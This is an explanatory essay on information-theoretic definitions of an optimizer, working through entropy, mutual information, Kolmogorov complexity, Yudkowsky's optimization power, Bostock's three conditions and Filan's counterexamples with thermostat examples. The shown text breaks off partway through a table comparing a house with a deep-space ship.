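# Is optimization a property of a system or of its environment? Information-theoretic definitions of an optimizer

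## The question and the measures used to state it

In mathematics, optimization is the search for the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value, and an optimization algorithm is a procedure that finds such an input or comes close. Researchers in artificial intelligence and the theory of agents use the word more widely. They call a chess player an optimizer because the player brings about outcomes that rank high by some standard, in this case wins, but they don't call a rock an optimizer. They agree about many such cases, but *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition is generally accepted and that people mostly feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

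Dovetail wants a definition because it believes the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize their surroundings strongly. The AI researcher Daniel Filan wants one that a programmer could check against a program's code, since training may produce an optimizer that nobody intended. Not everybody thinks the question is important. *A new definition of optimizer*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that an advanced drone might conquer worlds by reflex alone, and that people who fear dangerous machines could look for the danger directly.

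### Three questions in one word

The *device* is the part of the world that may or may not be an optimizer, and the *environment* is everything outside the device that it acts on or that affects it. In a heated room, the device is the thermostat with its heater, and the environment is the air in the room and the weather. Someone who asks whether the room contains an optimizer may have any of three questions in mind.

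One question is whether optimization is happening at all. For a room with a thermostat, this means asking whether the temperature returns to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window. Watching the temperature more or less answers this, without identifying the component responsible. A second question is which part of the world is doing the optimizing. It could be the thermostat, the person who set the dial, or the engineer who designed the mechanism. Sometimes there is no good candidate. A growing tree reliably develops toward its full-grown form, yet it is hard to say which part of it steers and which part follows. A third question is how strong the optimization is. A grandmaster and a beginner both try to win at chess, but the grandmaster is better at it.

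A high score for optimization strength does not show that a device is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a small space when the water could otherwise have gone almost anywhere, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, credit the human who searched for a tool that would hold water in. Conversely, *A new definition of optimizer* describes a person who starts a war to make things better and makes them much worse. That person is surely pursuing something, but would do badly on any score based on results.

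### Entropy and code length

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a thermometer shows whole degrees and the room can be anywhere from 10 to 25. The 16 possible readings form the *state space*, the set of ways the room can be at the chosen level of detail. A *probability distribution* gives each state a chance, with the chances adding up to one. If all 16 readings are equally likely, the best way to find the right one with yes-or-no questions is to halve the candidates each time, starting with "Is it 18 or more?" Four questions reduce the 16 candidates to eight, four, two and then one, so the *entropy* of the temperature is 4 bits. John Baez, in *What is entropy* (2024), describes entropy as the information we lack about a situation but could in principle learn.

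Now switch the heater on, and let the room be at 20 degrees half the time, at 19 a quarter of the time and at 21 a quarter of the time. "Is it 20?" settles the matter in half the cases, and one more question settles it in the others, which makes 1.5 questions on average. The general formula, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all states x and p(x) is the probability of each. For a given number of states, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note, the entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and it is zero when one of them is certain.

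Entropy belongs to a distribution over a set of states that somebody chose. A thermometer with half-degree marks would have 32 readings for much the same range of temperatures, and if all were equally likely the entropy would be 5 bits. Alex Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022) makes a related point about a switch. The switch holds one bit if it is on in half of all the possible states and off in the other half. If it is on in 99 percent of them it holds much less (the formula gives about 0.08 of a bit), and if it is on in all of them it holds nothing. Inspecting the switch's current position is not enough to find the number of bits, because that number also depends on its position in the other possible states.

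Entropy is an average over states. The corresponding quantity for a single state is its *code length*. Imagine that someone has to log the temperature of the heated room as an unbroken row of zeros and ones. To keep the log readable, no code word may be the beginning of another, and a good choice is 0 for 20 degrees, 10 for 19 and 11 for 21. The likeliest state gets the shortest word. Short words are scarce, since using 0 as a complete word rules out every longer word that starts with 0, and the best policy is to give a state of probability p a word of about

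log₂ (1/p) = −log₂ p

bits. A state with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, one with probability 1/16 gets 4, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,024 gets 10. Shannon proved that the best possible average length lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. In the heated room it equals the entropy exactly, at 1.5.

So the less probable an outcome is, the longer its code word. But the length depends on the distribution. A reading of 20 degrees takes 1 bit under the distribution for the heated room and 4 bits under the one for the unheated room. Anyone who measures optimization by the improbability of its results has to say which distribution applies.

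### Mutual information

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. In the earlier example of 16 equally likely temperatures, suppose a sensor reports only whether the temperature is "above" or "below" a threshold between 17 and 18 degrees. Either report leaves eight candidates, reducing the uncertainty from 4 bits to 3, so the sensor has 1 bit of mutual information with the room. Bostock, in the LessWrong post *Optimizers to define or not to define*, credits thermostats with just this one bit.

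A sensor with two possible reports can have at most one bit of mutual information with the temperature, and it reaches one bit only if both reports are equally likely. If the threshold is moved up to between 23 and 24 degrees, "above" leaves two candidates and removes 3 bits, but it occurs only one time in eight. "Below" leaves fourteen candidates and removes about 0.19 bits. The average, weighted by how often each report occurs, is about 0.54 bits. A sensor stuck on "above" has no mutual information with the temperature, however warm the room is.

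Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that exchanging X and Y does not change its value, so it cannot show which one influenced the other. A sensor's report matches the room because the room acted on the sensor, whereas a heater's setting may match the room because the heater acted on the room, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that processing cannot increase mutual information. Nothing computed from a single report of a one-bit sensor can therefore hold more than one bit about the temperature at that moment, though a series of reports may hold more.

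### Kolmogorov complexity

These measures all need a probability distribution, but *Kolmogorov complexity* applies to an individual object without one. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, gives the example of two strings of 64 binary digits. One can be described completely as "32 repetitions of '01'". The other looks irregular and presumably has no description much shorter than itself. If the digits came from tosses of a fair coin, both strings would have the same probability and hence the same code length, 64 bits, so the difference between them appears only in the length of the shortest program that prints each.

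Entropy can also be lower than complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that a source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex each message is.

*Description length* is the wider term, for the number of bits in any description of an object in a fixed language; Kolmogorov complexity is the shortest that description length can be. An obvious worry is that the answer will change with the language. Grünwald and Vitányi meet it with an argument about two programming languages, LISP and Java. Take the shortest Java program that prints x, and put in front of it a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. The two together do the job in LISP. The complexity of x in LISP can therefore exceed its complexity in Java by no more than the length of the translator, with a little extra to mark where the translator ends. A translator in the other direction gives the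 opposite bound, and so

|K_LISP(x) − K_Java(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two translators and is the same for every x.

The constant may matter a great deal for a short string, though it hardly matters for a very long one, and many of the standard examples in this debate have short descriptions. Suppose one account of a thermostat takes 40 bits in some language and a rival account takes 60, while the translator into another language takes 1,000 bits. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the 40-bit account will still be the shorter one in the other language.

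No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for the string, each of which gives an upper limit on its complexity, but there is no general way to prove that the latest is the shortest. A definition of an optimizer that relied on Kolmogorov complexity could therefore be exact and still not provide a way to test whether a system is an optimizer. Dovetail allows for this gap and looks for both a definition of optimizing systems and effective methods of detecting them.

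Probability and complexity meet in an inequality that Hutter lists among the main properties of K. For any distribution P that a program can compute,

K(x) ≤ log₂ (1/P(x)) + K(P),

up to a constant. The reasoning is that one way to describe x is to describe a distribution first and then give the code word for x under it. If the distribution is simple and makes x likely, the whole description is short. A description of behaviour by its goal can work in this way: an observer states the goal, which makes some actions likely, and then spends further bits wherever the device did something else.

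### Two senses of compression

Writers on optimization often call it a kind of compression, and they mean two different things.

In one sense, optimization narrows the range of states the world may end up in. Bostock speaks of compressing possible futures and requires the environment's entropy to be lower after the device has acted. The heater does this when it lowers the entropy of the temperature from 4 bits to 1.5. Altair's shortest description of optimization, "a decrease in entropy", uses the same sense, though he warns that the phrase hides many subtleties.

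In the other sense, a description of the device or of its behaviour gets shorter. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but anyone can describe it in a few words as wanting to win at go. The short description makes the player's moves easier to state and predict, but it does not narrow the outcome of any game.

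Either kind of compression can occur without the other. A machine could set a row of 64 switches to Hutter's irregular string every night, whatever positions people had left them in. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, the machine would remove 64 bits of entropy, but the pattern would presumably still take about 64 bits to write down. Conversely, a thermostat in deep space may produce a wider range of temperatures than the constant cold that would prevail without it, although its goal is still just as easy to state. Below, *narrowing* means the reduction in possible states and *shortening* means the reduction in description length.

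### Four answers

In the LessWrong thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a reader asks whether the distinction in the title depends on the observer, and the reply is that defining the distinction precisely is an open research question. There are four current answers to the question of where optimization resides.

- It is a relation between device and environment. For Bostock, the device must gain information about the environment and act on it in a way that narrows the environment's possible states.
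- It is a property of device and environment as one system. Alex Flint's term for such a whole is an *optimizing system*, which tends from many starting states to a few target states despite disturbance.
- It is a property of the device. Hubinger and colleagues hold that being an optimizer depends on the algorithm that the device runs internally, and that its outward behaviour does not decide the matter.
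- It is a feature of an observer's description. Orseau and colleagues, who write of agents rather than optimizers, calculate how probable it is, from a given observer's standpoint, that a system's behaviour comes from pursuing a goal rather than from following a mechanical rule.

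## An outcome unlikely without the optimizer

Before any of these four answers appeared, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to quantify optimization. His first example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would produce a vehicle. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, calls the Corolla optimized, though better cars are possible, because its designers had to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of designs. He counts hitting a smaller target as more optimization.

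### Counting the outcomes at least as good

To calculate the number, somebody has to supply a preference ordering and a measure over outcomes, which is a rule for how much weight each outcome carries. If there are finitely many outcomes, the rule can be to count each of them once. Take the outcome that occurred, call it x, and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high. Divide their total weight by the weight of all outcomes, which gives a probability, and take the logarithm:

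OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

OP stands for "optimization power". In an example from the wiki on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, a result in the best millionth of the possibilities has an OP of log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits.

The formula resembles the code length of a single state, but it applies to the whole set of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one. Every exact order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, and so is every exact arrangement of the atoms in a scrapheap, so if improbability alone counted, any shuffle would score highly. With outcomes ranked by how well they work as vehicles, a scrapheap scores close to zero because nearly every outcome is at least as good.

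In the room example, the 16 possible readings have equal weight and are ranked by nearness to 20 degrees, so 20 ranks first and 19 and 21 tie for second. A room at 20 scores 4 bits. A room at 21 scores log₂(16/3), or about 2.42 bits, because three of the 16 readings are at least as close to 20. If colder readings rank higher instead, a room at 20 scores only about 0.54 bits, because eleven of the 16 readings are at least as cold.

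The probabilities of the outcomes matter as much as their ordering. On a cold night, an unheated room would seldom get near 20 degrees. Suppose it has a 1 in 256 chance of being at 20, the same chance of being at 21, and a 1 in 128 chance of being at 19. On a mild evening, the same unheated room might have a 1 in 4 chance of being at 20, and a 1 in 8 chance each of being at 19 and 21.

| Weights on the 16 readings | Room at 20 | Room at 19 or 21 |
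|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4 bits | 2.42 bits |
| Unheated room, cold night | 8 bits | 6 bits |
| Unheated room, mild evening | 2 bits | 1 bit |

A room at 20 degrees scores from 2 to 8 bits depending on the row, although the thermostat is the same in every row.

Yudkowsky gives no single rule for choosing the weights. In his first post, he says that one can count outcomes. A month later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the number as how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed there were no optimization processes around. Counting gives the top row of the table, while measuring surprise gives one of the other rows, depending on the weather. The two methods agree only when every outcome would be equally likely without an optimizer.

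Defining optimization relative to an ordering also addresses a worry from physics. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system does not fall, so no device can narrow everything at once. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that will decide whether the world survives. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch but adds at least one bit somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. Nobody cares where the photon goes, and disorder has gone down relative to an ordering that ranks the switch's positions and ignores photons. A reader asked whether another mind might care only about the photon and regard the rescue of the world as a side effect, and the formula does not exclude that mind's ordering.

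### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who later co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's first post that you can tell little about how hard a target is to find from its size. In a large, smooth space where every slope leads to the best point, a very simple program will reach that point and get an enormous score. A larger target in a smaller space may be practically out of reach if the space has no structure to guide the search.

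A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave two tasks that illustrate the same point. The first is to write 10 million binary digits in which every digit matches its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can achieve it. The second is to write 10 million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. This task is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because far more strings qualify.

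Yudkowsky replied that effort and optimization power are separate quantities. The first task looks easy to people because they immediately see the short program that solves it. Someone who had to try strings at random, learning only whether each was right or wrong, would find it the harder of the two. Critics who want obvious solutions to score lower can give those solutions more weight in the measure, but then they bring their own intelligence into the problem. The reply is consistent, but it leaves Legg's simple program with its huge score, so the score can hardly be the way "to quantify the power of a mind" that the first post set out to find.

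The scale also gives misleading scores when goals are modest. Another reader describes a machine whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The machine vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. It scores only about one bit, because half of all tosses would have met the goal anyway.

### Finding the ordering

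So far the ordering of outcomes has been given, but an observer of an unfamiliar device has to infer it. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that unless there are limits on what the device might prefer, any behaviour can pass for the optimization of something. For example, an irregular string of 30 coin tosses could be attributed to a mind that wanted exactly that string.

Yudkowsky's test is whether the supposed goal shortens the description of what happens. Suppose an observer logs the temperature of the room on 100 evenings. If 16 possible temperatures are weighted equally, each reading takes 4 bits and the log takes 400. If the room was at 20 degrees every time, the observer can name the target once, in 4 bits, and add that the room always hits it, so the whole log takes little more than 4 bits. With only one evening, naming the target takes as many bits as it saves. Yudkowsky's answer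 to Hanson also relies on repetition. He says that most things people find it useful to call optimizers keep their preferences for longer than the interval between observations.

He adds a second condition, that no better description leaves out the goal. Saying that a coin "wants to land heads" fails this condition, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. By that standard, the 100 evenings don't show that a thermostat has a goal either, since "the room is always at 20" is as short as any description that includes one. He thinks it is useful to describe a system by its goal when an observer can disturb it so that its intermediate steps become unpredictable and can still predict where it will end up. He accepts that whether a system counts as having a goal then depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict people from the moving parts of their brains and not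 need to refer to their goals.

A high score does not by itself show that an optimizer is present, as one reader demonstrated with a short calculation. Suppose everyone knows that any optimizer in the neighbourhood would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The evidence depends on how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and how probable it is without one. Yudkowsky's formula gives neither probability, because it combines the chance of the actual result without an optimizer with the chance of every other outcome that is at least as good.

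### Defaults and utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), another LessWrong post, removes the ambiguity about weights by building a baseline into the definition. It uses a default distribution p, which states how probable each outcome would be if nobody acted, or if somebody took a default action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing this well. The post also gives a score to an action a, which may lead to several outcomes with probabilities p_a(x). It is the average of the scores of those outcomes:

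OP(a) = Σ p_a(x) OP(x).

The discussion under the post applies this to a robot that tidies a room. The owner gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so if the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. One critic complained that the more somebody knows about such a robot, the less its success surprises them, so knowledge would seem to turn optimizers into ordinary objects. But the formula calculates how surprising a tidy room would be if the robot were absent, and learning how the robot works does not change that. Greater confidence that the room would have stayed untidy raises the score. A second critic replied that the whole problem is then working out the default distribution. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure will reflect this only if somebody has already included it in p.

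A preference ordering also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The post suggests that reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count as more optimization if that outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. A *utility function* records this by giving each outcome a number. But these numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every number, or multiplying every number by the same positive constant, does not change which gambles are preferred, so it should not change the amount of optimization either.

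The post therefore measures utility upward from the worst outcome, u_min, and asks what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

OP_u(x) = −log₂ [ Σ_(y at least as good as x) p(y)(u(y) − u_min) / Σ_(all y) p(y)(u(y) − u_min) ].

The choice of zero and unit now cancels out, but the formula fails in the case that motivated it. The worst of the three outcomes adds nothing to either sum, so the two sums are equal for the second-best outcome. That outcome therefore scores 0 bits whether it is nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

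The post also rejects the formula for its sensitivity to the worst outcome. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2. The best of them scores −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe with utility −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to about 1.58 bits, close to what the plain ordering would give. The post gets the direction wrong, saying that an addition of this kind can make the score arbitrarily low, but its objection still holds because an event that cannot happen has nearly tripled the score.

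### Climbing an ordering

Alex Altair, who was the only writer of Dovetail's wiki when it began (*About this wiki*), thinks utilities are the wrong thing to add. In the discussion of the 2023 post, he argues that an agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, but that optimization only requires moving up an ordering. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* accordingly starts from two orderings, one of states and one of moments in time. A system optimizes if its later states rank higher than its earlier ones. It need not contain an optimizer, so a ball rolling downhill qualifies if lower positions rank higher.

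Two orderings are enough to say that a system is optimizing, but Dovetail notes that comparing the strength of two cases usually takes something more, such as a probability measure. Altair's own measure is the difference between two of Yudkowsky's scores. Write P_x for the probability of a state at least as good as x. Then the optimization in going from x to y is

log₂ (1/P_y) − log₂ (1/P_x) = log₂ (P_x / P_y).

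If the room warms from 12 degrees to 20, the number of readings at least as good as the current one falls from 14 of the 16 to one. The change scores log₂ 14, or about 3.81 bits, and a fall back to 12 would score −3.81. A thermostat that holds the room at 20 all through a freezing night scores zero because the state has not changed, although most people would say the thermostat is working hardest then.

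Altair's version inherits an acute form of Hanson's problem. Suppose a room with no heating drifts from 14 degrees to 17, 13, 22 and finally 11. Someone can rank these temperatures in the order they occurred, with 14 lowest and 11 highest of all. Under that ranking, the room moved to a higher-ranked temperature at every step and ended in the best of 16 states. It scores 4 bits, the same as a thermostat gets for reaching 20. *Defining optimization* lists such made-to-fit targets among the difficult cases. Dovetail does not think they are a serious threat, but it requires a good definition to make clear what is wrong with them.

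Altair compares orderings to suspicious coin tosses. Suppose one coin in 10,000 has two heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million attempts, so after such a run the coin is about a hundred times as likely to be two-headed as fair. An irregular run of 20 tosses is just as improbable for a fair coin, and someone could suppose that a trickster had rigged the coin to give exactly that run. But there are about a million possible runs. If a total chance of 1 in 10,000 is divided equally among coins rigged for each of them, the coin rigged for this run has a prior probability of about 1 in 10 billion, and a fair coin remains far more probable. The same reasoning applies to orderings. Any simple pattern in the final state, such as a row of heads, gives an observer reason to suspect a mechanism aimed at it, and Altair proposes measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

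This rules out the drifting room, because the ordering made to fit it takes as many bits to state as it explains. It also means that some real optimizers will go unnoticed for a time. The machine that sets 64 switches to an irregular string would not reveal its purpose on the first night, but an observer who came back the next morning and found the same string would have good reason to suspect an optimizer.

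### Utility as code length

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also examines an equivalence that another LessWrong writer, John Wentworth, worked out between utility and description length. It starts from a finite set of outcomes with a utility u(x) for each. Raise 2 to the power of each utility, and divide by the sum so that the results add up to one:

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x).

This makes m a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. It is not a forecast. It describes a world in which things tend to turn out well by the standard of u. The best code for that world gives x a word of length

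−log₂ m(x) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Now let an action produce outcomes with probabilities p_a(x). Taking averages on both sides gives

expected code length = log₂ Z − expected utility.

Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected code length. For utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the powers of 2 are 1, 2 and 4, and their sum, Z, is 7.

| Outcome | Utility | m(x) | Code length | Code length if all utilities double |
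|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits | 4.39 bits |
| Middle | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits | 2.39 bits |
| Best | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits | 0.39 bits |

Each unit of utility shortens the code word by one bit. An action that yields the middle outcome for certain has an expected code length of 1.81 bits, and so does a fair gamble between the worst and best outcomes, because both have an expected utility of 1.

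The last column shows why the 2023 post denies that these bits measure optimization power. Doubling every utility changes no preferences, but it widens the gap between the worst and best outcomes from 2 bits to 4. Each bit gained is one unit of utility gained, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. Doubling the utilities does not change Yudkowsky's score, because the ordering of outcomes stays the same.

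Wentworth also splits the expected code length into the entropy of the outcome and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the number of extra bits needed when a code is designed for m but the real probabilities are p_a. Suppose that the worst outcome is certain at first, and that a device replaces it with a fair gamble between the middle outcome and the best. The entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the divergence falls from 2.81 bits to 0.31, so the expected code length drops from 2.81 bits to 1.31. Expected utility has risen by 1.5 units, although the range of possible outcomes has widened. Maximizing utility always shortens the expected code length under m, but it does not always narrow the range of outcomes.

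This construction does not distinguish optimizers from other systems, because it works for every utility function on a finite set, including one that assigns a high value to a rock lying exactly where it lies. The corresponding m makes that position likely, so its code word is short, and the rock achieves the shortest length available. Conversely, any distribution m that gives every outcome nonzero probability defines a utility function u(x) = log₂ m(x). The construction therefore translates between two ways of stating a goal, whether the goal is sensible or silly. Telling a chess player from a rock would require an added restriction, for instance that m have a short description or that the device bring about states that m makes likely from many different starting points.

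### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan made the best-known objections to a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the family as definitions on which a device optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be if the device did not exist or its parts were scrambled at random. Yudkowsky's measure fits that description when its weights come from a world without the device.

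One of Filan's counterexamples is the bottle cap, which he credits to the researcher Abram Demski. Suppose that an open bottle carried in a bag for a day keeps its water once in 1,024 trips. With the cap screwed on, the water stays in, and this outcome scores 10 bits, more than the thermostat scored on a cold night. Filan, like Hubinger and colleagues, attributes the optimization to the cap's designer.

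Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's second condition excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than any account of what the cap is trying to do. But Filan distrusts this solution. A program might pursue a goal badly, with complicated mistakes that anyone can predict by reading its source code. The mechanical description would then be better than the goal-based one, and the program would stop counting as an optimizer once somebody had read its code. The definition would therefore fail people who want to inspect a program before running it, just when they need it most.

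Filan offers the liver as a case that the second condition does not cover. A liver is complex and hard to describe mechanically. Without it Filan would be dead and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were missing or behaved very differently. Given how the rest of his body works, he can hardly think of anything the liver could do that would make him richer. So it passes as an optimizer of his bank balance. He thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, though he considers this a less precise account of its behaviour.

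One reader could not see why describing the liver as raising its owner's bank balance was less precise than listing its chemical tasks, and the case depends on that claim. If the description has to predict everything the liver does to the blood, the list predicts far more and would do better on a test by description length. If it only has to predict whether the liver will act in the way that leaves its owner richest, the bank-balance description does better. Yudkowsky's condition does not say which facts the description has to cover, and the liver example relies on that omission.

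To repair the definition, another reader suggested that a high score might show only that a thing is *downstream* of an optimizer, meaning that it is a result of one. The cap and the liver are both products of powerful optimizers, human designers and natural selection respectively. Filan answered that this still gives the wrong goals. The Earth's crust greatly affects the number of Holiday Inns, but nothing that wanted hotels made it, and no optimizer of Filan's income made his liver. The reader then added that the device must actually be an effect of the optimizer, and that the definition should account for intermediate steps. The liver affects the bank balance through health, so it would be better to call it an optimizer of health.

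This improves the verdict, but it needs a stopping point. The liver affects health through blood chemistry, and blood chemistry through particular molecules. Under a definition that always prefers the nearer effect, everything ends up maximizing its own exact physical effects. The reader suggested penalizing complicated goals, perhaps measuring complexity relative to the concepts of the person judging. Then a layman might rightly call the liver a health optimizer, while a physician, who finds the chemical description simple, would prefer that description. Filan wants an answer that does not depend on who is judging. He suspects that "subgoal" is a computational notion, and that a good definition will have to refer to the algorithm a device carries out.

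Altair's version handles the cap more easily. Water that stays in the bottle from morning to night has not moved up any ordering, so a capped bottle scores zero bits. But a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees through the night also scores zero, so a definition that measures only the change from start to finish does not distinguish the two.

### A champion behind the player

The cap and the liver get credit without being optimizers. Filan later found the opposite case, in which an optimizer gets no credit. He modeled it on the *Frankfurt case* from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which somebody could not have done otherwise and yet seems responsible. For example, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it. The chip never switches on, and Alice still seems to be to blame.

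In Filan's version, he is playing go well, imagining what would follow from various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. The champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him and will take over if Filan starts to play very badly, dies or disappears. Filan's side would therefore be more likely to win without him, so the comparison with his absence implies that he is not optimizing for a win, even though he is plainly trying to win.

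The measure can wrongly rate a player who is trying to win as a far better optimizer for losing, as some invented figures show. If Filan wins 60 percent of such games and Shin would win 99 percent, then with Shin's play as the baseline, a win is worth −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.014 bits, and Filan's average score is below 0.01 bits. If the ordering is reversed so that losing ranks first, a loss has a default probability of only 1 percent and is worth 6.64 bits. Filan loses 40 percent of the time, so his average for losing is about 2.7 bits.

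The case is not a problem for the measure when the weights come from simple counting. If random legal moves would win one game in a million against this opponent, each of Filan's wins counts as about 20 bits, whoever is standing behind him. The measure fails when the baseline is what would happen if somebody removed or scrambled the device and let the rest of the world respond. Filan thinks that Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020), which looks at where a whole system tends to go, gives the right answer here, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

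A reader of Filan's post was less sure that the measure is wrong. If Filan's only aim is that his side should win, he does fall short of it by staying in his seat, and if he wants to win by his own efforts, he is pursuing a different goal and doing it well. But Filan does not know about Shin, and the same reader gave an example of how much that matters. Alice has lived all her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and she loves paintings, so she presses it often. In fact, it destroys them. Judged by results, Alice optimizes for the destruction of paintings. To avoid this conclusion, the observer can average over all the worlds in which someone might receive such proofs, since in most of them the button would create paintings. The observer must then choose whose probabilities to use for the average.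 If the observer uses their own, any device with different beliefs will look foolish, and to use Alice's, they must first find out what she believes.

Yudkowsky's formula takes an outcome, an ordering and a distribution, but not a device, so the bits belong to the outcome. Averaging them gives a score for an action. The formula involves a device only when somebody obtains the distribution by imagining that device gone. The score then measures the difference the device made in one environment, and it changes when Shin walks in, even though every move on the board stays the same. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the further example of a village idiot who, once told the password to an enormous forgotten bank account, can immediately bring about more than Einstein could.

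Yudkowsky always treated whether there is an optimizer as a separate judgement about which description predicts best. He last edited the LessWrong wiki's entry on the subject in May 2026, and GreaterWrong's *Optimization* now calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process", useful when supposing a target makes the outcome easy to predict. On this view, whether a process counts as an optimizer depends on how an observer predicts it. But the entry also describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans likely to hit improbable targets. Searching happens inside a device, and the 2008 formula would give the same score to a device that searched and to one that did not.

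## A device that learns about its environment and narrows it

Yudkowsky's formula scores an outcome regardless of what caused it. Bostock's definition requires a device that learns about part of its environment and uses what it learns to narrow that part. Bostock aims for a description that picks out the things people already call optimizers, rather than the true essence of the word.

### Three conditions

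A is the device, and X is the part of the environment it acts on, which Bostock calls the *domain*. Both letters stand for probability distributions over states. Observation turns A into an updated device, Obs_X(A), whose state depends on X. Action turns X into a new domain, Act_A(X), whose state depends on A.

The first condition is that observation raises the mutual information between device and domain:

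I(A;X) < I(Obs_X(A);X).

The second is that action lowers the entropy of the domain:

H(X) > H(Act_A(X)).

The third connects the other two. Write Imp(A,X) for the entropy that the action removes, H(X) − H(Act_A(X)). A device that has observed the domain must remove more than one that hasn't:

Imp(A,X) < Imp(Obs_X(A),X).

Bostock expects these inequalities to hold for most reasonable distributions of A and X, but not for all of them.

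A thermostat in a house can serve as a test. Suppose that without heating the temperature would be one of the 16 whole degrees from 8 to 23, all equally likely, so its entropy is 4 bits. The sensor reports only whether the room is below 20, which is true for 12 of the 16 temperatures, so the first report carries about 0.81 bits. Before that report, the thermostat's state was independent of the temperature, so the mutual information between them has risen from zero and the first condition holds.

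Now let the heating turn every temperature below 20 into 20 or 21 with equal chance, and leave warmer rooms alone.

| Reading | Chance without heating | Chance with heating |
|---|---|---|
| Each degree from 8 to 19 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 20 and 21, each | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| 22 and 23, each | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The entropy that remains is

2 × (7/16) × log₂(16/7) + 2 × (1/16) × log₂ 16 ≈ 1.54 bits.

The thermostat has removed 2.46 bits, which satisfies the second condition.

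The third condition requires a heater that cannot sense the room. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it runs for an hour, and an hour of heating adds 6 degrees. The range stays at 8 to 23 on tails and moves to 14 to 29 on heads. The combined distribution has an entropy of about 4.38 bits, so without observation the heater adds 0.38 bits, whereas the working thermostat removes 2.46. The notation is somewhat loose, however. Read literally, the second condition applies to the device before it has observed anything, and this thermostat would fail it at that stage. Bostock's remarks about thermostats assume that the device has already taken its reading.

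The conditions about information exclude things that would qualify as optimizers on entropy alone. Nothing inside a bottle cap changes with the water, so the cap gains no information about it. Bostock dismisses Filan's liver on similar grounds, because the liver has no information about the bank account. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever its input. It would remove all 4 bits, more than the working one does, but it observes nothing and so fails the first and third conditions. A theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd addresses how much narrowing a device can achieve without information.

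### The same thermostat in deep space

Bostock's counterexample, the most serious one, puts the thermostat in a spaceship far from any star. With the heating off, the temperature would stay at 2.725 kelvin forever, and with the heating on, it fluctuates between 20 and 22 degrees. To keep the numbers comparable with the house, we can assume the heated ship is at 20 or 21 degrees with equal chance.

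| Place | Entropy without heating | Entropy with heating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 4 bits | 1.54 bits | −2.46 bits |
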